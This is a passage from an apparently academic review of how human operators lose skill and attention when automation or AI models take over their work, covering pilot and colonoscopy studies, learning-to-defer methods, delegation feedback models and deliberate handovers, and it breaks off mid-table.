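Researchers have tested pilots more thoroughly than most other operators of automated systems. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. Those who had learned to scan the instruments and handle the controls well could still do so, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

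Airline pilots, by contrast, fly all the time but leave most of the work to automation. They can switch it off now and then to practise, and they are supposed to check what it does. Casner and colleagues tested whether this is enough to maintain their skills. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a full simulator. A second pilot sat beside them and carried out routine tasks on request, but gave no advice.

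The pilots could still fly by hand. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off. Yet when they flew the arrival without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer, they went off course on just one of 48 assigned courses. They strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They struggled more in the busy phase after abandoning a landing and climbing away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two manual conditions.

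Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to use radio beacons and a chart instead of the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them, and none had been practising this. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. But four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven were miles out at the point where they should have abandoned the landing, three went below the minimum safe altitude, and only one pilot made no errors of this kind.

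Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the alerts for instrument failures and then made some of the instruments give false readings:

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 75% left their assigned altitude | 81% |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 38% left their assigned heading | 56% |
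| All airspeed readings false | 100% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning | 94% |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many went on following the faulty instrument. When the airspeed readings were false, 14 of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off at most two warnings before they solved the problem, and the other half set off between four and thirteen.

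Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, a fraud analyst who rehearses the same three scams every quarter may be no better prepared for a new one.

The experimenters also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without aids. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues think pilots who follow what the automation is doing may keep their cognitive skills, while those who let their minds drift lose them.

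This is plausible, and it would mean that good monitoring protects skill as well as attention. But the correlations are rough, since they come from only 16 pilots. They may also have a simpler explanation, which is that easily distracted people navigate badly whatever they did during the previous ten years.

### Why the pilot studies seem to disagree

Other researchers have been much more pessimistic about hand flying. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 US airline pilots to fly five manoeuvres in a simulator, using only basic instruments and without a briefing. The manoeuvres were a takeoff, an engine failure during takeoff, an instrument landing approach, a missed approach and a holding pattern, in which the aircraft circles while it waits. An examiner graded each from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline transport licence. The average grade was below 4 on all five,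 ranging from 3.2 for the takeoff to less than 2.4 for holding.

In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The autopilot failed late in a simulated night flight, and the pilots had to follow the radio beams down to the runway by hand. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed outside the limits for a licence test. The captains' typical deviation from the beams was more than twice that of the first officers.

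These results are compatible with the finding that the 747 pilots' hand flying was mostly intact, because the two studies counted errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and colleagues used a much tighter limit and also measured small deviations throughout the approach. A pilot who flies less smoothly than before, but never dangerously, would score well in the first experiment and worse in the second. Even among the long-haul captains, 20 of 27 stayed within the limits.

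The choice of pilots probably matters too. The 747 pilots were volunteers, and Haslbeck and colleagues warn that highly skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer. To avoid this bias, they had the airline pick pilots at random and roster them for their own experiment, although two volunteers replaced captains who fell ill. If the 747 volunteers were better than average, ordinary pilots may fly by hand somewhat less well than Casner and colleagues found, and navigate even worse.

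Each of the low grades in Gillen's study covers several skills, because an examiner marks the whole manoeuvre. Pilots did worst at holding, which they rarely if ever do on basic instruments and which requires them to work out where they are as well as control the aircraft. The low grade for holding could therefore reflect poor navigation as much as poor manual control.

These experiments compared pilots with an official standard or with each other, and none tested the same pilots before and after years of automated flying. A low score could mean that a pilot has lost a skill or that they never had much of it, especially on equipment they haven't used since flight school.

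### Recent practice and total experience

If skill depends mainly on recent practice, an operator's years of service are a poor guide to whether they can take over. Most of the pilot studies support this. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave pilots a demanding manual task, and an examiner judged that a significant proportion flew it poorly. Recent hand flying affected their performance, but longer-term manual experience did not. Airspeed control was one of the skills that depended on recent practice, and other researchers cite poor airspeed control as a cause of many accidents.

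The captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' study had over four times as many flight hours as the first officers but flew less accurately. They had made far fewer recent landings, as is usual on long-haul routes. But they were also about 20 years older, had left flight school about 20 years earlier and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their last two simulator sessions had focused on executive decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. Any of these factors could have contributed to the difference in accuracy.

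*Flying the Needles* (2016) separates some of these explanations. It tested four groups, captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets, again on a manual approach using basic instruments. The 126 pilots were randomly selected. Long-haul pilots did worse, and fleet predicted performance better than any other factor. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than time since flight school, total flight hours or hours on that type of aircraft.

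Adding long-haul first officers matters because they get little practice but haven't had a captain's long career. If age or time since flight school were the main problem, rank should have mattered more than fleet. The comparison isn't perfect because the fleets fly different aircraft, but it is the best evidence that pilots lose fine control through lack of recent practice.

Gillen's results seem to conflict with this, since pilots of large aircraft did no worse than pilots of small ones, even though they make far fewer landings. But the two groups had only 12 and 18 pilots, and a five-point grade can't pick up small differences. Gillen also notes that the pilots of large aircraft had more experience of older, less automated planes, which may have made up for their lack of recent practice. The study is too small to show that recent practice doesn't matter. The pilots also rated their own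 skills higher than the examiner did, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on operators' ratings of themselves.

Haslbeck and colleagues cite two often-discussed accidents as signs of poor manual flying skills. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings failed and the autopilot disconnected. French investigators found that the crew had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Asiana flight 214 struck a seawall at San Francisco in 2013. American investigators found that the pilots had mismanaged the descent and had not noticed that the automatic throttle was no longer controlling their speed.

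Both accidents show how much a handover can demand, but neither is clear evidence that skill fades. The Air France crew had never been taught the skill they lacked, so they could not have lost it, and the Asiana crew failed partly at monitoring.

The pilot studies suggest that a designer should estimate skill fade separately for each part of the job. An operator who still handles the controls smoothly may be unable to work out which instrument is wrong. Most handovers from a model that makes decisions require diagnosis and judgement, so the slower decay of physical skills is little help. Casner and colleagues also limit their reassuring result about hand flying to pilots who had once mastered it, so it may not apply to operators who have only ever worked alongside a model.

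### Does AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

The best-known evidence of deskilling from modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel, mainly to look for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). The standard performance measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with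 more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

In examinations done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the AI caused the drop, then in about one patient in 17, doctors were missing adenomas they would have found a few months earlier.

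There are other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the later period. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The records give the reason for the examination as "unknown" for more than a third of the unaided patients, so the researchers could only partly adjust for such differences.

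The results with AI switched on also make it plausible that the mix of patients changed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before they had AI at all. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' own performance had fallen and that the AI made up only part of the loss. But both later figures would also be lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

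Chance may also explain part of the fall. Rates fell most in the two centres that started with the highest rates, by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points, and by only about 4 points and 1 point in the other two. When a centre has an unusually good three months, its next three will tend to look worse even if nothing has changed. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but also suggest that centres with low rates had less room to fall.

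In an independent commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) adds that it is unclear whether all of the later patients without AI had been randomly assigned to that group. Zhou also points out that the study lacks data on withdrawal time (how long the doctor spends looking while pulling the camera back out). Without it, we can't tell whether the doctors had lost skill or were just working faster.

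Even if AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later examinations without AI, an average of 34 each in about three months. People with decades of experience are unlikely to lose a skill they still use several times a week. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. This would be a loss of attention or a change of habit, which more practice might not fix.

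A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found instead that detection without AI held steady at one centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms, and the researchers matched patients with similar characteristics. Three years of data are more reassuring than three months, although this was an observational study at a single centre.

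Neither study shows what would happen to a doctor who worked without AI only once every few months, because the doctors in both studies still did a large share of their work unaided. Analysts using a fraud model with 99.5% coverage do far less unaided work. Regular unaided work may even have protected performance at the single centre, where results stayed steady, but that study had no comparison group without such work.

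In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) nevertheless derive a decay rate from the colonoscopy figures. They treat the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% as a 21% loss of capability over 12 weeks, and calculate that doctors lose about 2% a week. They also treat a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of skill over a 20-year career. But a pilot who has lost only a little skill can still fall just below the pass mark and fail.

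Park and colleagues concede that a rate fitted to a single time point leaves no data to check the fit. A steady rate of decline can always be fitted to a starting value and one lower, later value. To tell skill decay from a bad quarter or a change of patients, a designer needs to measure the same operators' unaided performance several times, on cases of similar difficulty, after gaps of different lengths.

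## Putting the operator's decline into the deferral rule

The standard deferral rule cannot use the fact that an operator's unaided accuracy falls as the gaps between handovers get longer, even if a designer has measured it.

### The standard rule

Designers usually train a deferral rule to minimise the errors of the model and the human together. Let *r* be 1 if the model hands a case over and 0 if it keeps it. The loss on that case is

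loss = (1 − *r*) × [model is wrong] + *r* × [human is wrong]

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. If the model keeps the case, the expected loss is the model's chance of being wrong. If it hands the case over, the expected loss is the human's chance of being wrong. The best rule is therefore to hand over whenever the human's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. If the model has a 70% chance of judging a payment correctly and the analyst has an 80% chance, the analyst should get it.

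This loss is hard to minimise directly because it is always either 0 or 1, and small changes to the model usually don't change it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a smooth substitute. They add a "hand over" output to the model's outputs for its possible answers. Training raises the output for the correct answer on every case, and the handover output only on cases the human got right. For the payment above, the best answer's output would settle at 0.7/1.8, or 39%, and the handover output at 0.8/1.8, or 44%. The handover output is larger, so the payment goes to the analyst, as the best rule requires.

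In this method, the human's accuracy can vary from case to case, but not over time or with the number of handovers. The training data make this limitation worse because, as Mou and colleagues point out, the human has to answer every case in the training set. The method therefore estimates the accuracy of somebody who was answering everything, whereas at 99.5% coverage the same person answers one case in 200.

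### When accuracy depends on the number of handovers

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an operator who gets *n* handovers a month has an accuracy of

0.60 + 0.35 × *n*/(*n* + 5)

This operator is right 60% of the time with no practice and approaches 95% with a lot. The 5 in the formula is the number of monthly handovers needed for half of that improvement.

The operator currently gets 50 handovers a month and is right on 91.8% of them. A new version of the model could take 45 of those cases and would be right on 93% of them, while the other five are still too hard for it. Under the standard rule, the model should keep the 45, since 93% is more than 91.8%.

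| | Operator's accuracy | Operator's errors a month | Model's errors on the 45 cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 handovers | 91.8% | 4.09 | none | 4.09 |
| 5 handovers, if accuracy stayed the same | 91.8% | 0.41 | 3.15 | 3.56 |
| 5 handovers, after accuracy falls | 77.5% | 1.13 | 3.15 | 4.28 |

Errors rise by 0.19 a month, although the designer expected them to fall by 0.53. The expected saving comes from the 45 cases on which the model does better than the operator did. But the operator now does worse on the five hard cases, which adds 0.72 errors.

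Remeasuring the operator and reapplying the standard rule wouldn't reveal the mistake. The operator is now right only 77.5% of the time, so the case for letting the model keep the 45 looks even stronger. If the model is right on 80% of the hard cases, it used to be worse than the operator on them but is now better, so under the rule it should keep those too. The operator then gets no handovers and falls to 60% accuracy. The total is 4.15 errors a month, still more than the original 4.09, and the system no longer has a competent person to fall back on.

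A gradual increase in handovers wouldn't reveal it either. Going from 5 handovers a month to 10 raises total errors from 4.28 to 4.47, because the operator takes on more cases before becoming good at them. The total peaks at about 4.51, near 16 handovers, and only drops below 4.28 at around 40. A designer who tried a small increase would probably conclude that handovers do harm.

The answer changes if the operator needs more practice. With 10 in place of 5 in the formula, accuracy is 89.2% at 50 handovers a month and 71.7% at 5. The total is then 5.42 errors a month with 50 handovers and 4.57 with 5, so fewer handovers are better even after the decline. This operator loses more accuracy than the other one did, but was so much less accurate than the model on the other 45 cases that leaving them to the model prevents more errors than the decline adds.

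So the right rule depends on the measured curve, and counting live errors is a poor way to measure it. The designer would need roughly 900 months of one operator's work at each setting to reliably detect the difference between 4.09 and 4.28 errors a month. Testing accuracy directly is much quicker, because about 200 test answers from operators who get five handovers a month would distinguish 77.5% accuracy from 71.7%.

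Timing also matters, because the saving comes immediately and the decline comes later. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, applies a standard rule from dynamic programming to choices of this kind. The designer should change the arrangement if

immediate gain + *γ* × (difference in future value) > cost of changing

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. The future value depends on the skill each choice leaves behind, and it assumes that the designer makes the best choices from then on.

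Suppose the first operator's accuracy falls towards 77.5% with a half-life of 48 days, Krakauer's figure for cognitive skills. The monthly error rate would stay below its old level for about three months. For about nine months, the total number of errors since the change would stay below what it would have been without the change. A one-month trial would therefore look like a success, and the change would actually be a success if the company planned to replace the whole system within nine months.

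### FALCON, in which work tires the human

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present FALCON, a learning-to-defer method in which each handover changes how well the human will do on later ones. They believe it is the first to work this way. But FALCON models a decline caused by too much work, while an operator who rarely gets a handover gets worse from doing too little.

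The accuracy of FALCON's simulated human rises over the first few cases of a session, then declines along an S-shaped curve towards a floor. In the tests with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the human started at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaked at 80% to 100% and could fall to between 40% and 50%. The peak came after 5 to 20 cases in a session of 200, and the steepest part of the decline came after 50 to 100.

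A workload counter tracks where the human is on this curve. It goes up by one when the model hands over a case and stays the same when the model keeps it. It resets to zero only between sessions, to represent a night's rest.

The deferral rule depends on both the current case and the human's workload so far. Zhang and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning. Training runs the rule through many simulated sessions, gives it a point for every correct answer by the human or the model, and shifts it towards the choices that led to higher totals. Because later answers count too, the rule can learn to save the human for hard cases, or to hand over a case the model would do better on if that will warm the human up for later ones.

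The designer can set a lower and an upper limit on the human's share of the work. Training penalizes any breach of these limits and increases the penalty until the share falls within them. For example, limits of 55% and 65% produce coverage (the model's share) of about 40%.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on four sets of images, averaging accuracy over all levels of coverage. FALCON beat the best of the others by 0.9 to 3 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, when they trained every method for one particular type of human, its lead grew from 0.8 points if the human barely tired to 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5 points with rapid fatigue. We would expect this pattern if FALCON's advantage comes from taking fatigue into account.

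All the humans in these tests were simulated. The most realistic test took its fatigue curve from radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON still did best in that test.

FALCON greatly overestimates how well an operator's skill holds up when handovers are rare. Its warm-up effect restarts every session, so it can't represent a skill that fades over months. Someone who gets one case per session always handles it at their initial accuracy, even after ten quiet months. The warm-up does reflect a real effect, as people returning to a task often need a few cases to get back into it. It resembles the awareness that Bainbridge's plant operators built up by arriving early for a shift.

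The lower limit on work is more useful. A designer who wants each operator to get at least 20 handovers a month could make that a training constraint, and the program would look for the least harmful cases to hand over. FALCON can't show whether 20 is the right number, because its humans don't get worse when idle. Its limit also applies only to one human's average total. A designer would need separate limits for each operator and each kind of case, or the program could meet the target with 20 easy cases of the same kind.

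FALCON could probably be adapted to disuse. The designer would need to replace the workload counter with a measure of recent practice that rises with each handover, fades between handovers and carries over from one session to the next. The program could then learn how many handovers are worthwhile. But a simulated session would have to cover months. A year at 1,000 cases a month is 12,000 cases, compared with 100 or 200 in the published tests. The simulated operators would also need a realistic curve of skill decay, and the available estimates are rough.

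### EDA-L2D, which tracks recent answers

In EDA-L2D, a method by Mou and colleagues, the model hands over a case when the human's *current* chance of being right is at least the model's. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, estimates the human's chance from each case and a record of whether the human's latest answer was right. The method makes no assumption about why a person's accuracy changes.

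That record is available for every case during training, but in real use it exists only for cases that the model handed over and somebody later checked. Between handovers, the network keeps receiving the last known result.

One experiment used the accuracy curves of three people who had each labelled 200 photographs. One of them was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then got much worse. In simulations based on that person's curve, EDA-L2D raised the combined accuracy of the human and model by 3.3 percentage points, from 90.4% to 93.7%. The gains for the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 points. When Mou and colleagues replayed the labellers' actual answers, the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), although the smallest could easily be due to chance.

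They also simulated radiologists reading chest X-rays over a working week, using a fatigue pattern that they took from a study of trainee radiologists and deliberately exaggerated. The score, which was the chance of ranking a random patient with a condition above one without it, rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

Feedback on the human's performance accounted for little of the gain on the photographs. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points, because the network had learned during training when each person tended to get worse. Feedback helped more when the person departed from the usual pattern, raising accuracy by as much as 0.58 points in one test with a temporary lapse.

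When an operator's skill fades over months, a designer can't learn the schedule of that decline in advance. The method would then have to rely on feedback, and rare handovers provide very little of it. Five handovers a month produce only 15 answers in three months. If the operator's true accuracy is 77.5%, an estimate from 15 answers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the accuracy may have changed in the meantime. At 50 handovers a month, a single month gives a standard error of about 4 points.

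Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rarely hands over can't detect when a tired expert has recovered. It can also overestimate an operator whose skill is fading from disuse. If the operator's last answer was right, the network keeps receiving "right" as its input for weeks while the skill fades, and the next hard case may go to someone who can no longer handle it. After a wrong answer, the model may hand over even less, which gives the operator less practice and the designer less evidence about the operator.

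They suggest handing over occasionally just to get feedback. They take the idea from *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which studies experts whose availability and accuracy change while the system is running. In one of its tests, three experts gradually swap the categories of text they are good at. These changes happen no matter whom the system consults, so consulting an expert only provides information. Handing over to an out-of-practice operator would also give the operator practice, which makes the handover more valuable.

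Even perfect tracking of the operator's accuracy wouldn't solve the problem in the invented example. Mou and colleagues show that tracking helps only if the human is sometimes better than the model and sometimes worse. On the 45 disputed cases, the operator starts slightly worse than the model and then falls further behind, so the model would still keep all 45 and the system would still make more errors than before. To avoid this, the designer has to include the effect of handovers on accuracy in the deferral rule, as FALCON does for fatigue.

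### Whether the decline can lock itself in

A small decline in an operator's skill could grow into a complete loss if the model responds by handing over less and fewer handovers make the operator worse still. Two recent papers study this feedback loop mathematically. Both use "delegation" to mean passing work from a person to an AI, the opposite of a handover.

In Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, a person has a skill *θ* between 0 and 1 and delegates a share *p* of their tasks to an AI with skill *a*. The two quantities change at the rates

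change in *θ* = *θ*(1 − *θ*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − *Δpθ*]

change in *p* = *κp*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they do themselves, especially if they still have a lot to learn, and forget in proportion to how much they delegate. *Δ* is the strength of forgetting. In the second equation, people delegate more whenever the AI performs better than they do, and *κ* sets how quickly they respond.

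This system has two stable outcomes. Depending on where they start, the person ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything. Someone who starts exactly as skilled as the AI eventually loses the skill entirely if they delegate more than (1 − *a*)/(1 − *a* + *Δa*) of their work. With *Δ* = 2, that threshold is a third for an AI with a skill of 0.5, but only 5% for an AI with a skill of 0.9. A better AI therefore makes it easier to lose the skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's simulations, it can also prolong the period in which delegation seems to be helping.

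The two outcomes exist only because the person responds to results. If coverage *p* is fixed, skill settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + *Δp*) wherever it started. Fixing coverage therefore prevents a small decline from feeding on itself, but skill can still decline. With *Δ* = 2, someone who delegates 20% of their work ends up with a skill of 0.67, and someone who delegates 95% ends up with less than 0.03.

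That last figure gives a designer reason to doubt the model, since the airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment left most of their flying to automation and could still fly by hand. The mismatch may arise partly because the equations measure practice as a share of all tasks. Under these equations, an operator who handles 50 cases out of 1,000 loses as much skill as one who handles 500 out of 10,000, although the second gets ten times as much practice.

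The equations also assume that a skill that is never used eventually disappears, and that somebody who always works alone eventually becomes perfect. In the model, the unaided person therefore always overtakes the AI eventually, so delegation always looks worse in the long run. This doesn't follow if the AI is better than any human can become. Huang and Vishnoi offer the model as a guide to the general pattern, not as a forecast for real people, and they find the same two outcomes in several variants. In one variant, people learn something by studying the AI's answers, and the bad outcome leaves them with some skill instead of none.

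Park and colleagues reach a more dramatic conclusion with similar equations. Their "enrichment paradox" is that a better AI can make people and AI together more fragile. Human capability *H* changes at the rate

change in *H* = *α*(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

where *D* is the share of work delegated, *α* is the speed of learning and *β* is the speed of forgetting. People delegate more if the AI is more capable than they are, and also if others around them delegate. In simulations of 100 people, capability stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's capability was below 0.80. It was 0.59 with an AI at 0.85, and 0.16 with an AI at 0.90. Park and colleagues therefore propose a critical threshold near 0.85, though they call it a hypothesis that follows from their equations, and say that current evidence does not support it directly.

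They also describe the loss as practically irreversible, because the factor (*H* + 0.01) in their equation makes people with almost no capability learn very slowly. But even under that equation, someone who starts from zero and stops delegating needs only six or seven times as long to reach half of full capability as they would if learning didn't depend on existing skill. Whether that is slow enough to count as irreversible depends on *α*. Early experiments on skill loss found fast relearning, which suggests that the loss can be reversed.

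Compulsory practice helps in these simulations, but less than the relative gain suggests. Park and colleagues report that when the AI's capability is 0.90, doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more human capability, which is a rise from 0.16 to 0.31. Doing 40% of tasks without AI raises it to 0.53.

The feedback loop in these papers is credible, although the permanent lock-in is not well supported. The loop requires only ordinary psychology and a rule that hands over less as the operator gets worse. A company that regularly retrains its deferral rule on recent results has such a rule, even if nobody intended it. A sensible precaution is to require someone's approval before retraining can reduce an operator's handovers below a set number.

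### Why a better model can leave a weaker fallback

In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation may let its operators' skill decline rather than fund enough practice, even when it foresees the decline and bears the full cost of every missed error.

In their model, people look for errors with the help of an automatic checker. The checker sometimes breaks down, and everyone knows when it has, so a breakdown is an announced handover of all the work at once. Gan and Gan measure each source of evidence in units of d′², the square of sensitivity, because independent sources then simply add up:

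total d′² = 0.25 + human skill + checker

Without special training, people have a detection rate of 0.25, and the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%. Human skill decays by 15% per period. The organisation can rebuild it by paying for training or by keeping some routine work for people to practise on, which is slower and more expensive than letting the machine do that work. A working checker has a 3% chance of breaking down in the next period, and breakdowns tend to last, so it is unavailable 20% of the time in the long run.

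Gan and Gan calculated the cheapest policy for three checkers and simulated a breakdown after a long period of normal operation:

| Checker | d′² of the checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
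| Most informative | 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation misses fewer than 1% of errors on a normal day and nearly 80% on the day the checker fails. People without any special training would miss 87%, so the reviewers have lost almost all their expertise. The gap between the three organisations then closes, because each starts rebuilding skill at once.

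The organisation gives up practice because extra skill adds very little to a checker that already catches nearly everything. Suppose its reviewers have a skill of 2 and could raise it to 3. This would increase detection by about 7.5 percentage points alongside the weakest checker, but by only about 0.1 alongside the best. During a breakdown it would add 12 points, but a breakdown has only a 3% chance of starting in the next period, and skill decays while the organisation waits for one. Practice on a normal day is therefore hard to justify on expected cost alone.

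This explanation requires that people contribute something while the checker works. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI is more productive than its workers but may fail, which makes the workers' skill valuable. Gan and Gan argue that in such a model, a better checker would not by itself make skill less valuable. But the firm still has a reason to neglect that skill, since involving the workers lowers output today. Singh and colleagues add an opposing incentive, because workers value jobs that build their skills and a firm may have to keep them involved to recruit them.

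The numbers in Gan and Gan's table are illustrations, and no organisation has been shown to behave this way. The numbers also depend on the reviewers' evidence being independent of the checker's. While the checker works, reviewers who simply go along with it add less than the reviewers in the model do. The table covers only breakdowns that people know about. If the checker failed silently, nobody would know to start rebuilding.

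In the model, the best checker is still the best choice on average. Over a long run that includes breakdowns, the organisation that uses it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organisation with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. During breakdowns, however, the first organisation misses 41.3% and the second misses 23.0%. A designer who cares only about the total number of missed errors should accept this, but one who has to guarantee a minimum level of safety at all times should not, particularly if errors are more common during breakdowns. That could easily happen, for example if the same software change disables the checker and introduces the errors.

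Organisations that don't bear all the harm from their mistakes keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects only 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

Reviewers can also catch more errors during a breakdown simply by flagging anything that looks slightly suspicious. If they accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, the organisation with the best checker detects 50.6% of errors at the start of a breakdown instead of 21.5%. This works only if the organisation is able to delay or recheck the extra cases.

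The more direct solution is to require a minimum level of unaided detection. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always keeping enough skill to detect at least half of all errors during a breakdown. For an organisation that bears the full harm, this requirement adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the lowest-cost policy already meets it. With the best checker, it raises the cost from 0.70 to 0.81 per period, or about 15%. That is still much less than the 1.20 with the intermediate checker, so in this model the organisation can use the better machine and still give its people the practice they need.

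## Handing over on purpose during live work

Gan and Gan's calculation suggests that an organisation can feasibly maintain a minimum level of unaided skill, but operators still need practice. One option is a deliberate handover, in which the designer gives the operator a case or a stretch of work that the model could have handled. This could keep operators alert enough during a shift to notice silent failures, or it could stop their skills from fading over months. Those two aims need very different amounts of manual work, and researchers have tested the effect on attention much more than the effect on skill.

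### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used the simulated flying tasks from the 1993 complacency experiment, in which people back up an automatic routine that monitors the engines. Their experiment had three 30-minute sessions. One group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over. For the control groups, the routine ran throughout.

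All the groups caught few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then received a handover and worked manually for ten minutes. Both caught significantly more failures once the routine was running again.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers for the US Navy, gives detection rates for what appears to be the same experiment. The 18 participants, who were not pilots, caught about 35% of the failures in the first 40 minutes. In the first ten minutes after the manual period, the two groups with a handover caught about 60%, compared with roughly 30% in the control group. In the 1993 experiment, people caught over 75% of malfunctions when they did all the monitoring themselves and about 32% when they backed up the automated routine. Ten minutes of manual work therefore seems to have recovered around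 two thirds of the detection lost to automation, at least for a while.

The experiment gives weaker evidence on whether to schedule handovers or trigger them by poor monitoring. People in the triggered group got a manual period if they detected less than 57% of failures, but the average was only 35%, so most of them probably got it anyway. Such a trigger would also be hard to use in live work, because someone would have to know how many failures the operator missed.

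Experienced pilots also benefited from the handover. Without it, they caught about 70% of malfunctions when working by hand and 55% with the routine running, so they had less to regain than the other participants.

The benefit faded over the remaining 40 minutes. In another experiment, people took over the monitoring once in the second session and once in the third, and their detection afterwards was better than before the first handover. The researchers thought that repeated handovers might prevent the decline indefinitely, but an experiment that lasted two hours at most is weak evidence for that.

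Handovers can also come too often. In another experiment in Morrison, the computer could take over the steering for two minutes at a time, and people switched between manual and automatic steering 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes. According to a preliminary analysis, performance got worse as the number of switches rose. The decline was smaller when people chose when to switch.

### A longer test of attention

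In a 2021 follow-up, Avril, Cegarra and colleagues compared people with and without planned manual periods over 90 minutes. The abstract reports where people looked, which is only indirect evidence of whether they would catch a failure. The detection rates are in Avril's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Automatisation de l'information et fiabilité*.

Eighty students did three tasks at once, including watching four gauges with the help of an automatic routine. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the routine dealt with none, 56%, 87.5% or all of them, depending on the group. In each group, ten students took over the gauges completely in the fourth and seventh ten-minute periods, and the other ten did not.

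The students with a perfect routine are the closest match to operators whose model hardly ever fails. Without manual periods, they looked at the gauges for 77 seconds in the first ten minutes and 22 seconds in the last ten. With manual periods, the figures were 76 and 36 seconds, so the handovers reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. The times for the group with handovers also show how briefly each one helped:

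| Ten-minute period | Seconds spent looking at the gauges |
|---|---|
| 3rd | 49 |
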